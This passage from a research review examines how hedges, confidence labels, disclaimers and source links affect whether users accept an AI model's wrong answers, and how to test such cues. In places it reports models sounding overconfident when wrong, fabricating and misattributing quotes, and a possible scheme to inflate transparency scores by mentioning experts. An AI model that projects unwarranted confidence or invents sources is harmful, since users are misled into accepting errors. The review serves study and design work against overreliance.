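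The 25 people in that version relied on both confident phrases and plain statements, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time. After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. These readers treated a plain answer as a confident one, so an assistant that hedges its doubtful answers gains little by adding "I'm certain" to the others, and doing so makes any error among them look worse.

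The game is good evidence that people understand hedges, but poor evidence of how often they will act on them. Its 90% figure for hedges is far above anything in the medical experiment, where people still accepted roughly 70% of hedged answers. Players in the game could choose to look something up without having to do it, and no plausible explanation followed the hedge to persuade people to accept the answer.

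Three further versions each had 25 new participants and ran for 50 rounds, with feedback after every choice. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking it up. In one version, the phrases always matched whether Marvin was right. In another, Marvin was confident about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and in the third it hedged on five right ones.

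Both kinds of mismatch lowered scores while they lasted. After the confident errors, scores stayed lower even in later rounds, when the phrases were reliable again. This agrees with the interviews by Warren and colleagues, in which people were more forgiving of low confidence on a right answer than of high confidence on a wrong one. For a designer choosing a threshold, this suggests that early missed errors may do more long-term harm than early false alarms. The groups were small, though, and real users seldom learn immediately whether an answer was right.

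Most of the same researchers then used a similar game in *REL-A.I* to test phrases of moderate confidence, such as "I believe it's". Each of 50 participants played with two assistants that used the same moderate phrases, but one also used very confident phrases and the other also used hedges. Participants relied on the moderate phrases significantly less when they came from the more confident assistant. So "I believe it's" can work as a hedge in one product and as reassurance in another.

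People also relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation. When an assistant opened some answers with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", people rated it as much warmer and relied on it 1.7% more on average. That effect is small, but it means a friendly opening just before "I'm not sure" partly counteracts the hedge. An evaluator should therefore test a hedge within the assistant's normal style, including its greetings and usual mix of confident answers.

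### Do models hedge when they are likely to be wrong?

An assistant's own hedges are useful as cues only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Zhou and colleagues also tested this in nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They asked each model 284 multiple-choice questions in 49 different ways, for a total of about 125,000 queries.

When the researchers asked only the question, only 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this to 16%, and asking them directly to express their certainty raised it to 65%. Across all these prompts, 20% of answers contained a confident phrase and 14% contained a hedge.

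The hedges did carry some information. Answers with a hedge were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers with a confident phrase and 25% for guessing. About two thirds of the hedged answers were therefore wrong, a respectable share for a cue. The confident phrases were the greater problem, since a user who trusted "I'm certain" from these models would have been misled 47% of the time.

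Zhou and colleagues traced the shortage of hedges to the training stage that adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. Human raters in the data used for this training were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest the same cause. They also suggest that once a model has given an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it, so the explanation sounds sure even if another answer was almost as likely.

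Newer evidence is consistent with this second idea. Sanz-Guerrero (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models rate their confidence more accurately when their answer is presented as something the user wrote. This improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining and narrowed the gap between models that had only been pretrained and those also tuned to follow instructions. A designer could use this to trigger a hedge. The system would show the model its finished answer as a user's claim, ask how likely it is to be right, and add the hedge if the number falls below the threshold.

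Overconfidence has also persisted in other ways since the 2023 models. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, still describe models as often sounding very confident. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, found that large models tuned on human feedback were better calibrated in general but could become worse calibrated on easier questions. Calibration was also persistently weak on questions about people. Both findings matter for hedges because users are least likely to check answers to easy questions or biographical details.

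*MetaFaith* (2025) reports that prompting a model to reflect on its own uncertainty substantially improves how well its wording matches its internal uncertainty. These prompts work on any model that follows instructions, so a designer can try them on a hosted assistant.

A hedge that matches the model's internal uncertainty may still not match its accuracy. Better wording can only convey uncertainty the model already has, so it cannot flag errors the model makes consistently.

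None of this 2025 and 2026 work counts how often the newest assistants hedge on wrong answers in ordinary use, so designers have to measure it on their own products. They can have experts mark a sample of answers right or wrong, then sort the answers by whether they contain a hedge. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers contain a hedge and 20 of those are wrong, while 80 of the other 950 are wrong. Hedged answers are then wrong 40% of the time and unhedged ones about 8%, so a hedge is a good reason to check. But only 20 of the 100 wrong answers contain a hedge, and users who learned to rely on hedges would accept most of the other 80. In that case, the designer would do better to add hedges based on a separate signal than to ask the model to sound more modest.

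## Prompting users to check sources when confidence is low

A prompt to check sources gives users a way to act on the doubt, which a hedge alone does not. Designers have to decide whether to show the prompt only when confidence is low, whether to name the claim to check, and whether to include a link or the relevant passage.

### How much work each design leaves

The wrong answer about spironolactone and acne shows how the work shrinks as the message becomes more specific.

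| What the assistant shows | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|
| Static disclaimer: "This assistant can make mistakes." | Decide whether this answer needs checking, find the doubtful claim, find a source, find the passage, compare |
| Bare check prompt: "Confidence is low. Please verify this answer." | Find the doubtful claim, find a source, find the passage, compare |
| Prompt that names the claim: "Check whether the FDA has approved this drug for acne." | Find a source, find the passage, compare |
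| The same prompt with a link to the FDA label | Find the passage, compare |
| The same prompt with the label's list of approved uses | Compare |

Asking users to check only doubtful answers can save a lot of time. In the earlier invented example, the strict threshold flagged 150 of 1,000 answers, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones. At three minutes per check, verifying only the flagged answers would take 7.5 hours, while following a static disclaimer and checking every answer would take 50 hours.

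A quoted passage lets the user quickly compare an answer with its source, but the user then depends on the system to choose the right passage. For example, a sentence about doctors treating acne with spironolactone would seem to confirm the false claim that the drug is approved for acne if the quote left out the word "off-label". If the system finds a passage that plainly contradicts its answer, it should correct the answer instead of asking the user to notice the contradiction. Quoted passages are more useful when the system cannot settle the question, for example because two sources disagree.

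### Static disclaimers

In 2024, a small notice at the bottom of ChatGPT's interface read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, doubts that the notice does enough to reduce overreliance and assumes that most users will ignore it.

Experiments on similar notices support that doubt, although they measured what people thought of a text and not whether they checked it. In a study of 508 people by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data made no significant difference to how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Their existing attitudes mattered more. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments in which the type of disclaimer had no effect on how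 people perceived AI-generated scientific texts. In one of them, an evaluative writing style lowered the text's credibility, but information about AI's limitations did not. In July 2026, TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* described a research review that found warning labels may be a weak safeguard for the AI advisers that organisations deploy.

These results suggest that static disclaimers cause little general distrust. They do not prove that such notices never prompt readers to check a text, since someone can find it credible and still look it up.

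Warnings that a chatbot is not qualified to give medical advice have become rare. Researchers gave 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers, and only 1% of outputs from 2025 included such a warning, according to EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*. The study had not yet been peer reviewed, and it did not count simple advice to see a doctor, so the models may still have sent many people to check. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who expects the change to make people worry less about false medical advice and use the tools more. The disclaimer experiments give some reason to doubt that the warnings had much influence, but they tested scientific texts, not answers to people's own health questions.

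### How people say they check answers

Warren and colleagues studied confidence and source cues with interviews, a survey and an experiment. In the interviews, held in March 2025, they showed eight US users aged 16 to 29 mock-ups of a chatbot discussing a medicine's side effects. Interviewees interpreted a confidence percentage differently, which is a particular problem for prompts to check sources because one interpretation removes the reason to check. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Users could draw the same conclusion when no prompt appears, just as some programmers assumed that unmarked code was correct.

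Most interviewees wanted sources as well as a confidence level, so that they could see what the confidence was based on. They disagreed about how many sources were enough, with answers ranging from one credible source to at least ten. They preferred evidence that opened inside the answer over evidence in a pop-up, and excerpts over bare links, because excerpts took less effort to verify. One said they would probably not check a source when in a rush. Another proposed bolding the less certain parts and asking the user to fact-check them.

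In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month, almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave, and reading what other people had written on the subject. Asking the chatbot how confident it was came among the least common. A prompt to check an outside source therefore fits their habits better than a prompt to question the assistant.

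People checked for different reasons: 58.5% wanted to be sure for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing the information on, and 38.9% thought the subject was important. For health questions, 79% said it would be important to know when the chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. This supports a looser threshold for prompting users to check medical answers than cooking tips, so that medical answers trigger more prompts.

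### What 5,151 people made of the cues

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as an instruction to water the plant every day. The answer came with no cue or with one of five:

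- **Confidence label:** "high" or "low" confidence under the answer, with a "Learn more" link.
- **Percentage:** 85% or 30% confidence.
- **Bubble:** a high or low confidence rating in a separate, more prominent chat bubble.
- **Source label:** icons for the sources, with no confidence level.
- **Sources and wording:** the same icons, plus a sentence that expressed high or low confidence. For the plant, the low-confidence version said that few sources gave the same instructions and told people to double-check with a gardening resource.

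The low-confidence wording comes closest to a prompt to check sources. As in the experiment on "I'm not sure", the level of confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as low confidence 3.62 on average, compared with 3.77 for those marked as high confidence. The difference is statistically clear in such a large sample, but it is small, and the low-confidence answers still scored well above the middle of the scale. Average ratings for correct and incorrect answers differed by the same amount (3.77 and 3.62), so the arbitrary confidence label affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

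The researchers found no significant difference in ratings among the four confidence cues, including the one that told people to double-check. The wording of that cue may be part of the reason. The medical answers already told people to consult a healthcare professional, so the low-confidence version added only that sources disagreed. For the physics question, it warned of possible disagreement in the math world about how to find acceleration, which was not believable because the answer applied Newton's second law. People may dismiss a prompt more easily when it gives an implausible reason than when it gives none.

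Most interviewees had preferred percentages, yet people trusted the chatbot significantly less with a percentage than with a confidence label or source label. The experiment did not test whether the extra trust with labels went to correct answers, so the lower trust with percentages is not necessarily a fault.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the type of cue made no significant difference to trust or overall impression, while correctness made a very large one. Warren and colleagues reasonably conclude that people ultimately judge a chatbot by its accuracy. But this is only weak evidence against cues, which have to influence the decision people make before they know whether the answer is right. Outside an experiment, people may never find out.

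Trust also fell further among people who had seen high confidence (by 0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues advise designers to favour cautious indicators, partly because confident errors damaged trust. But people who saw high confidence generally began with a better opinion of the chatbot, so some of their larger fall may reflect that higher starting point. The researchers also suggest that confidence cues worked less well on medical answers. People rated those answers as less accurate overall, but the effect of confidence on accuracy ratings did not differ significantly by topic.

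The main limitation is that participants looked at a picture and gave ratings. They could not open a source and did not have to accept or reject the answer, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would double-check the answer when told to.

Sohn, Hong and Park recorded source checking in a small pilot, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. They gave six people trivia questions with an assistant's answers and a "View Source" button. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer included "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it did not. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated. Half of the assistant's answers were right, and an answer can be right even if its source is unrelated. The paper does not report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so some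 of these rejections may have been underreliance. With six participants, the study is at most weak evidence that expressing doubt can prompt users to open a source that is one click away.

### Links that most people never open

Some of the researchers behind the hedge experiment later studied links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants looked for sources to verify details and took contradictions within an answer as a sign that it was unreliable.

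The researchers then gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The assistant answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

| | Answer alone | Explanation only | Links only | Explanation and links |
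|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Opened a link under a right answer | n/a | n/a | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Opened a link under a wrong answer | n/a | n/a | 27.9% | 22.1% |

Adding links to a bare answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten points and raised acceptance of right ones by six, which is the effect designers want from a cue. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

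But links helped less when the assistant also explained its answer, as most assistants do. With both an explanation and links, people accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, almost as many as with a bare answer, and were more confident in their final choice (5.61 out of 7 compared with 4.92). Dropping the explanation would lower people's overall accuracy if the assistant is usually right. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 69% of questions right with links only and 74% with both.

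Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. Overall, people opened a source about a quarter of the time, much less than the survey answers might suggest. In the think-aloud study, where a researcher was watching, participants opened one 64% of the time. An evaluator who observes users in person may therefore see far more checking than will happen in the product.

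Opening a source helped only modestly. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them. If a check prompt persuaded everyone to open a source, and the new readers did as well as those who already chose to, users' accuracy when the assistant was wrong would rise only from about 27% to 37%. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but users still had to find the relevant passage and understand it, and many evidently failed at one of these steps.

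### Contradictions inside the answer

In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

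The researchers did not plan these contradictions or assign them at random, and they occurred on only three questions, so something else about the questions could explain part of the gap. Still, people accepted seven in ten of these answers, even though anyone could spot the problem without opening a source. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. A check prompt could also specify what to compare: "The answer says more than two thirds, but its own figures give about half." Checking this takes the user seconds, although a system that can write this message should usually fix the answer first.

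### Quoted passages with coloured confidence marks

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested an assistant that drew on 162 research documents and quoted from them in its answers. The 26 participants, who worked in film, journalism, games and other creative fields, each used it in two 20-minute sessions to develop script ideas about climate change. In both sessions, the quotes had numbered badges that opened the source documents when clicked. In one session, the assistant also underlined each quote in a colour, and clicking a quote opened the document at that passage.

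The colours came from a text comparison, not from the model's own confidence. An exact match with the source scored 1.0, a partial or paraphrased match between 0.4 and 1.0, and a quote that shared only scattered keywords below 0.4. Quotes scoring at least 0.8 got a green underline, those from 0.4 to 0.8 yellow, and the rest red.

| Average per person | Badges only | Badges and coloured quotes | Difference |
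|---|---|---|---|
| Times they pointed at a citation | 3.46 | 21.35 | Significant |
| Source documents opened | 1.77 | 2.58 | Not significant |
| Looks at a source of under 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | Significant |
| Trust in the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 5.11 | Significant |
| Information overload (1 to 7) | 2.15 | 2.88 | Not significant (p = 0.066) |

Pointing rose sixfold, but nearly 95% of it was at the coloured quotes, which in the other session were plain text with nothing to point at. People pointed at the numbered badges less often than before, about once each. Opening a document is better evidence of checking, but document openings did not rise significantly.

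The colours directed attention. Among the 18 people who pointed at both kinds of quote, low-confidence quotes drew 3.24 looks each and high-confidence quotes 0.86. The researchers reviewed all 84 quotes with a yellow or red underline and found that 79 (94%) were wrong. The model had made up 37 of them, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The underlines were far more precise than the thresholds in the invented example, and they marked only about 6% of the 1,340 quotes.

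The check is this precise because it only tests whether the quoted words appear in the document, which is easy to do. A green underline does not mean that the quote is current or supports the point. One participant complained that some sources were out of date, and another said that answers about hydrogen were misleading. The researchers did not review the green quotes, so the number of errors among them is unknown. They also do not report whether any invented quotes ended up in the scripts. The rise in trust might therefore be justified because the colour system works, or it might have made people less careful with quotes that were genuine but misleading.

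### Checking in real conversations

Links have become much more common in assistants' answers. When Kim and colleagues collected answers in the summer of 2024, ChatGPT gave no sources for any of their questions, even with web browsing allowed, so they took links from Perplexity AI, a search assistant that supplied five to ten per answer. ChatGPT now commonly provides its own, but it is hard to find out how often people use them because conversation records usually show only what the user typed.

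Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from two collections, one of conversations that users had shared publicly and one of conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to release. A language model labelled each user message as "checking" if it asked for evidence, grounds or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and as "challenging" if it disputed the answer or offered a correction. Any other message that carried on from a checkable claim counted as accepting it.

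Of the 368,644 replies to a checkable claim, 28.7% checked or challenged it. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned the assistant in more than 70% of those replies. That tenth included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, compared with 5.2% of those about writing.

Biswas and Lin also looked at answers that suggested checking the evidence or seeking confirmation. After these, the ratio of checking to accepting was 23% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 24% higher. After answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratios were 10% and 4% higher. The results are encouraging for prompts to check, but they don't show that the prompts cause more checking. They adjusted for topic, model, answer length and position in the conversation, but a model may suggest verification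 mainly when its answer is weak, and users might have questioned those answers anyway.

The records also miss most of the checking that a prompt is meant to encourage. They do not include link clicks or web searches, so a user who confirmed the answer on the FDA's website and then continued the conversation would count as accepting it. Users who left without replying do not appear at all, so the records do not show when people abandoned an answer. The recorded checking consists largely of asking the assistant about its own claim, and a model that is consistently wrong may repeat the error. A single reviewer tested the labels and agreed with 89% of those for checking and 92% of those for challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the labeling model missed.

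### When a link or label passes for proof

The main risk with source cues is that people treat the cue itself as evidence. Several participants in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment wrote that links made an answer more credible, whether or not they had opened them. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that a link made it seem as if the system had done research. Sohn and colleagues cite earlier work in which citations raised trust even when irrelevant, and report that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations do not support the answer.

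In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, those who trusted the chatbot more were less accurate when its first answer was wrong (p = 0.028) and more accurate when it was right. A source link that raises trust without leading users to check the source therefore improves accuracy when the answer is right but reduces it when the answer is wrong.

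Missing links also influence people. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 29 participants said they had gone against the assistant because it gave no sources. If an assistant attaches links to only some answers, the lack of links on the others acts as an unintended low-confidence cue, and users may reject correct answers because of it.

An answer can sound sourced without any link. Biswas and Lin found language that invoked research, experts or reports in 31.9% of answers and a web address in 1.33%. The true gap is smaller, because in a small audit about a third of the phrases their detector counted were false alarms, and saved conversations lose some of the links users saw. Biswas and Lin still argue that evaluators should count claims of authority separately from sources a user can open. Otherwise a company could improve its transparency score by having its assistant mention experts more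 often.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Say what the label means.** Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a confidence score represents and where it comes from. "These words appear in the cited report" is harder to mistake for a guarantee than a green line or "85% confident".
- **Show the passage with the claim.** They also suggest expandable excerpts inside the answer. They cite an experiment on fact-checking in which evidence in drop-down panels increased people's engagement with sources.
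- **Move the sources up.** Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting links or placing them above the explanation, since an explanation may reduce people's tendency to open them. The diagrams in the medical highlighting study, which also contained explanations, led to fewer link clicks too.

None of these studies tested whether the changes make users less likely to accept wrong answers. A designer could combine the changes in a check prompt that also reports a failed search, such as "No FDA document found that lists acne as an approved use." With this wording, users can see what the system looked for and have no link to mistake for support.

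More evidence also gives users more to read. One participant in the study by Xu and colleagues called the quotes "a big wall of text", and several said they lacked the time to check further. A check prompt can limit the reading by showing the passage only beside the claim that triggered the prompt.

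## Testing whether a cue cuts accepted errors without spreading distrust

Published results on cues vary so much from task to task that a designer has to test a cue on the product's own users and questions. The test has to count both the wrong and the right answers that people stop accepting because of the cue. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust, appear only on answers without a cue or after the experiment has ended, so the test also has to cover uncued answers and later use.

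### Choosing the groups

The simplest useful design randomly assigns people to see the assistant's answers with the cue, see the same answers without it, or work without an assistant. The third group provides the baseline for acceptance and shows whether the assistant helps at all; in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, it did not.

The assistant's own accuracy is another baseline. Passi and colleagues describe a strict score that reaches 1 only when users accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. They consider this hard to achieve in practice and offer a simpler criterion, that the person and the AI together should do better than either would alone.

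An evaluator should assign people, not individual answers, to the groups with and without cues. If everyone sees cues on some answers, and the cues make people warier of the assistant in general, they will accept fewer answers of both kinds, and comparing cued with uncued answers will miss much of the harm.

The system should also run its signal for the group that sees no cues and record which answers would have carried a cue. Otherwise, the evaluator would compare the cue group's uncued answers, which the signal rates as safer, with a mix of safe and doubtful answers from the other group.

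### Choosing the share of right answers

Many experiments use an assistant that is wrong half the time, which gives researchers plenty of wrong answers to study but hides most of the harm from distrust. A test that matches a good product's error rate has far fewer wrong answers, so it needs many more participants.

Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time and each participant answers 20 yes-or-no questions, so each sees about two wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 50% at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 385 wrong answers in each group. That means roughly 190 people per group, and more in practice because one person's decisions to accept or reject answers tend to be similar.

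This cue would give users ten more correct answers per 1,000. If it also lowered acceptance of right answers from 90% to 88%, they would lose 18 correct answers. Detecting that two-point fall takes about 3,800 right answers per group, so a small study can easily find the benefit and miss a harm almost twice as large.

A study can cut costs by showing more wrong answers than the product would produce and then reweighting the results to the product's real accuracy. This assumes people treat an assistant that is right half the time the same way as one that is right nine times in ten, which may be false.

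### What overall acceptance and ratings hide

Suppose two cues lower overall acceptance by the same amount on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The evaluator has to separate right answers from wrong ones because the overall drop doesn't show whether users rejected more errors or more correct answers.

| | No cue | Cue A | Cue B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 900) | 810 | 810 | 760 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 60 | 10 | 60 |
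| Overall acceptance | 87% | 82% | 82% |
| Users' correct final answers | 850 | 900 | 800 |

Cue A removes most of the overreliance and Cue B only makes people reject right answers, yet a report of overall acceptance would describe them identically. Each count should then be split again by whether the answer carried a cue:

| | Answer with a cue | Answer without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Acceptance falls if false alarms cause underreliance | Acceptance falls if distrust spreads |
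| **Wrong answer** | Acceptance should fall | Acceptance rises if people take a missing cue as approval |

Ratings can mislead even more than overall acceptance. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each judge 18 responses from an AI system. Some responses were true, some were false, and in four of the five groups some were refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question." GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written true and false answers to the same questions, so differences in topic could not explain the ratings.

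People were more satisfied with the false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. A company that chose between designs by satisfaction alone could therefore prefer one that gives confident wrong answers to one that refuses when it has no answer.

Once people know whether an answer was right, as in the survey experiment by Warren and colleagues, their trust depends mostly on that, so trust ratings collected after feedback are a poor measure of the cue's effect.

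### Highlights, a disclaimer and a withheld answer compared

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured reliance on right advice separately from reliance on wrong advice. They recruited 400 US workers through Prolific and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each person answered two five-option logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas and jellybeans in two photographed jars.

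For each question, people answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. They could earn a small bonus at both stages. The researchers sampled good and bad advice at equal rates and asked participants not to use outside sources. The advice came in one of four versions:

- **Plain:** a recommended answer with an explanation.
- **Static disclaimer:** the same advice, followed every time by a sentence that told people to verify it and adapt it to their problem.
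- **Highlights:** the same advice with red on tokens whose generation probability was below about 0.37 and pink on those between about 0.37 and 0.61. The researchers tidied the marks by hand so that they covered whole words.
- **Withheld answer:** reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

The researchers had people's first answers, so they could leave out cases where someone already agreed with the advice and look only at whether people switched to it. This kept 87% of the cases on the LSAT questions.

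| LSAT questions, first answer differed from the advice | Plain | Disclaimer | Highlights | Withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain advice. A ratio of 1 means that people followed right and wrong advice equally often.

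On LSAT questions, highlights lowered overreliance by 18 points (p = 0.01). The share of people who switched to right advice also fell, by 14 points, but that fall was not significant (p = 0.1). Bo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the interventions reduce overreliance at the expense of useful reliance, but here the data firmly support only the reduction in overreliance. A 14-point fall is still large enough to worry about, and the experiment was too small to show whether it was real, since each percentage is based on roughly a hundred answers at most.

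How much this matters depends on how often the assistant is right. When a person and the assistant disagree, the good choice is to switch if the assistant is right and not to switch if it is wrong. If the assistant is right in half of 1,000 disagreements, the LSAT rates give 550 good choices with plain advice and 570 with highlights. If it is right in 90% of them, they give 638 with plain advice and 530 with highlights. The calculation assumes that the uncertain 14-point fall in switching to right advice is real and that people would react in the same way to a better assistant.

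For the jar estimates, the researchers counted advice as useful if it was closer to the truth than the person's own first estimate. Highlights made no significant difference to how often people moved towards useful advice at all, or moved more than halfway. The only significant drop was in how often people adopted the advised number almost exactly, which 47% did in the plain version and 30% in the highlighted one (p = 0.02).

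That strict measure can count a sensible response as underreliance, or failing to follow useful advice. Someone who first guesses 300 chickpeas, sees advice of 450 and settles on 400 would count as underrelying, even though 400 is much closer than the advice to the true 403. The jar result is therefore better evidence that highlights made people hesitate than that they made people worse off.

None of the versions significantly changed final accuracy on either task. On the LSAT, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% after advice. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the assistant had it.

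The disclaimer was the only version with a significantly better ratio, and only on the LSAT. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which disclaimers barely changed what people thought of a text, but this study measured decisions instead. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last in everyday use. Designers should still include a group that sees a static disclaimer, because a cue that needs a signal, a threshold and a display is hard to justify if one fixed sentence works as well.

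People's ratings did not match their behaviour. Highlights were the only version that people rated significantly lower on all three final questions, which asked whether the advice was accurate, was helpful and made them more confident. Yet on the LSAT, people who saw highlights gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones (p = 0.03). They also spent significantly longer on the advice, relative to their first attempt, than people with the plain version.

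Asking participants to answer before they see the assistant's advice makes it easy to see who changed their mind, but it also makes them think first, which Bo and colleagues note may itself reduce overreliance. People who ask an assistant straight away might rely on it more. A test for a product used that way should show the advice with the question and use the group without an assistant as its baseline.

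### The net gain on 1,000 answers

An evaluator can combine the effect of a cue with the number of answers it flags. Let *G* be the rise in users' accuracy on wrong answers that carry a cue, and *L* the fall on right answers that carry one. Then

net change in correct answers = *G* × (wrong answers flagged) − *L* × (right answers flagged)

The hedge experiment gives trial values for *G* and *L*. Compared with no hedge, first-person hedges made people 8.4 points more accurate when the answer was wrong and 3.7 points less accurate when it was right. The table applies these effects, and those of impersonal hedges, to the strict and loose thresholds from the earlier invented example of 1,000 answers, 900 of them right.

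| | Gain on wrong answers | Loss on right answers | Strict: 60 wrong and 90 right flagged | Loose: 80 wrong and 270 right flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 8.4 points | 3.7 points | +1.7 correct answers | −3.3 |
| Impersonal hedges | 15.2 points | 11.7 points | −1.4 | −19.4 |

With the strict threshold, first-person hedges give users about 5.0 more correct answers on the flagged errors and 3.3 fewer on the false alarms. Impersonal hedges reduce acceptance of errors more than first-person hedges do, but they do worse overall because they also reduce acceptance of the assistant's correct answers much more.

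A cue helps only if the share of its flags that are deserved is higher than *L* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from a deserved flag and *L* is the loss from an undeserved one. That break-even share is about 31% for first-person hedges and about 43% for impersonal ones. The share of deserved flags is 40% at the strict threshold and 23% at the loose one, so only first-person hedges at the strict threshold help.

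This illustration uses exploratory estimates, and the difference between a gain of two answers and a loss of one is well within their error. The text of *I'm Not Sure, But…* also gives 92.2% for the unhedged right answers, while its figure gives 92.9%. With 92.2%, first-person hedges gain 2.3 answers at the strict threshold and lose 1.4 at the loose one. Because the hedges were placed at random, these estimates probably understate their benefit.

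The larger uncertainty concerns the answers without a flag. At the strict threshold, 810 of them are right, so a one-point change in how often people accept them is worth about eight correct answers, several times the net effect on the flagged ones. A comparison with the group that never saw a hedge takes this into account. Applied to the same 1,000 answers, the estimates for each group give:

| | Correct answers of 1,000 |
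|---|---|
| No assistant | 766 |
| Plain answers | 830 |
| First-person hedges | 881 |
| Impersonal hedges | 885 |
| Accepting every answer | 900 |

On this count, both kinds of hedge gain more than 50 answers, mostly because people who were shown some hedges accepted more of the correct answers that had none. That difference may be chance. If it is real, a missing hedge reassures users, which is useful only while few unflagged answers are wrong. The last row also shows that, with an assistant this accurate, people in every group would have done better by accepting every answer, so a cue has to be precise before users gain from overruling the assistant.

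### Logging whether people check

Evaluators should record what people do to check an answer, because self-reports are unreliable. In the hedge experiment, people said they had based their decision on the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but the software recorded a click on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some people may have misremembered, and others apparently counted reading the list of link titles as using the sources. One wrote that they assumed an answer was right if a title agreed with it.

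A useful log records link clicks, searches, time spent on sources, and whether the assistant's answer and the user's final answer were correct. The evaluator can then see whether people who check make fewer mistakes. Asking people why they skipped checking also helps. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, some participants who did not verify answers wrote that they trusted the AI. Other participants noticed that the assistant's certainty did not always match the quality of its answers. A more prominent cue might help people who skip checking because they trust the AI, but the mismatch calls for a signal that tracks answer quality more closely.

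Writing and planning tasks have no single answer to accept or reject. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a GPT-4 chatbot's responses and looked for them in people's finished work. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities, ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave them a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts from the article and 20 false travel details. For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that people kept. For the equipment, it was based on how much worse people ranked the items with the chatbot than without it.

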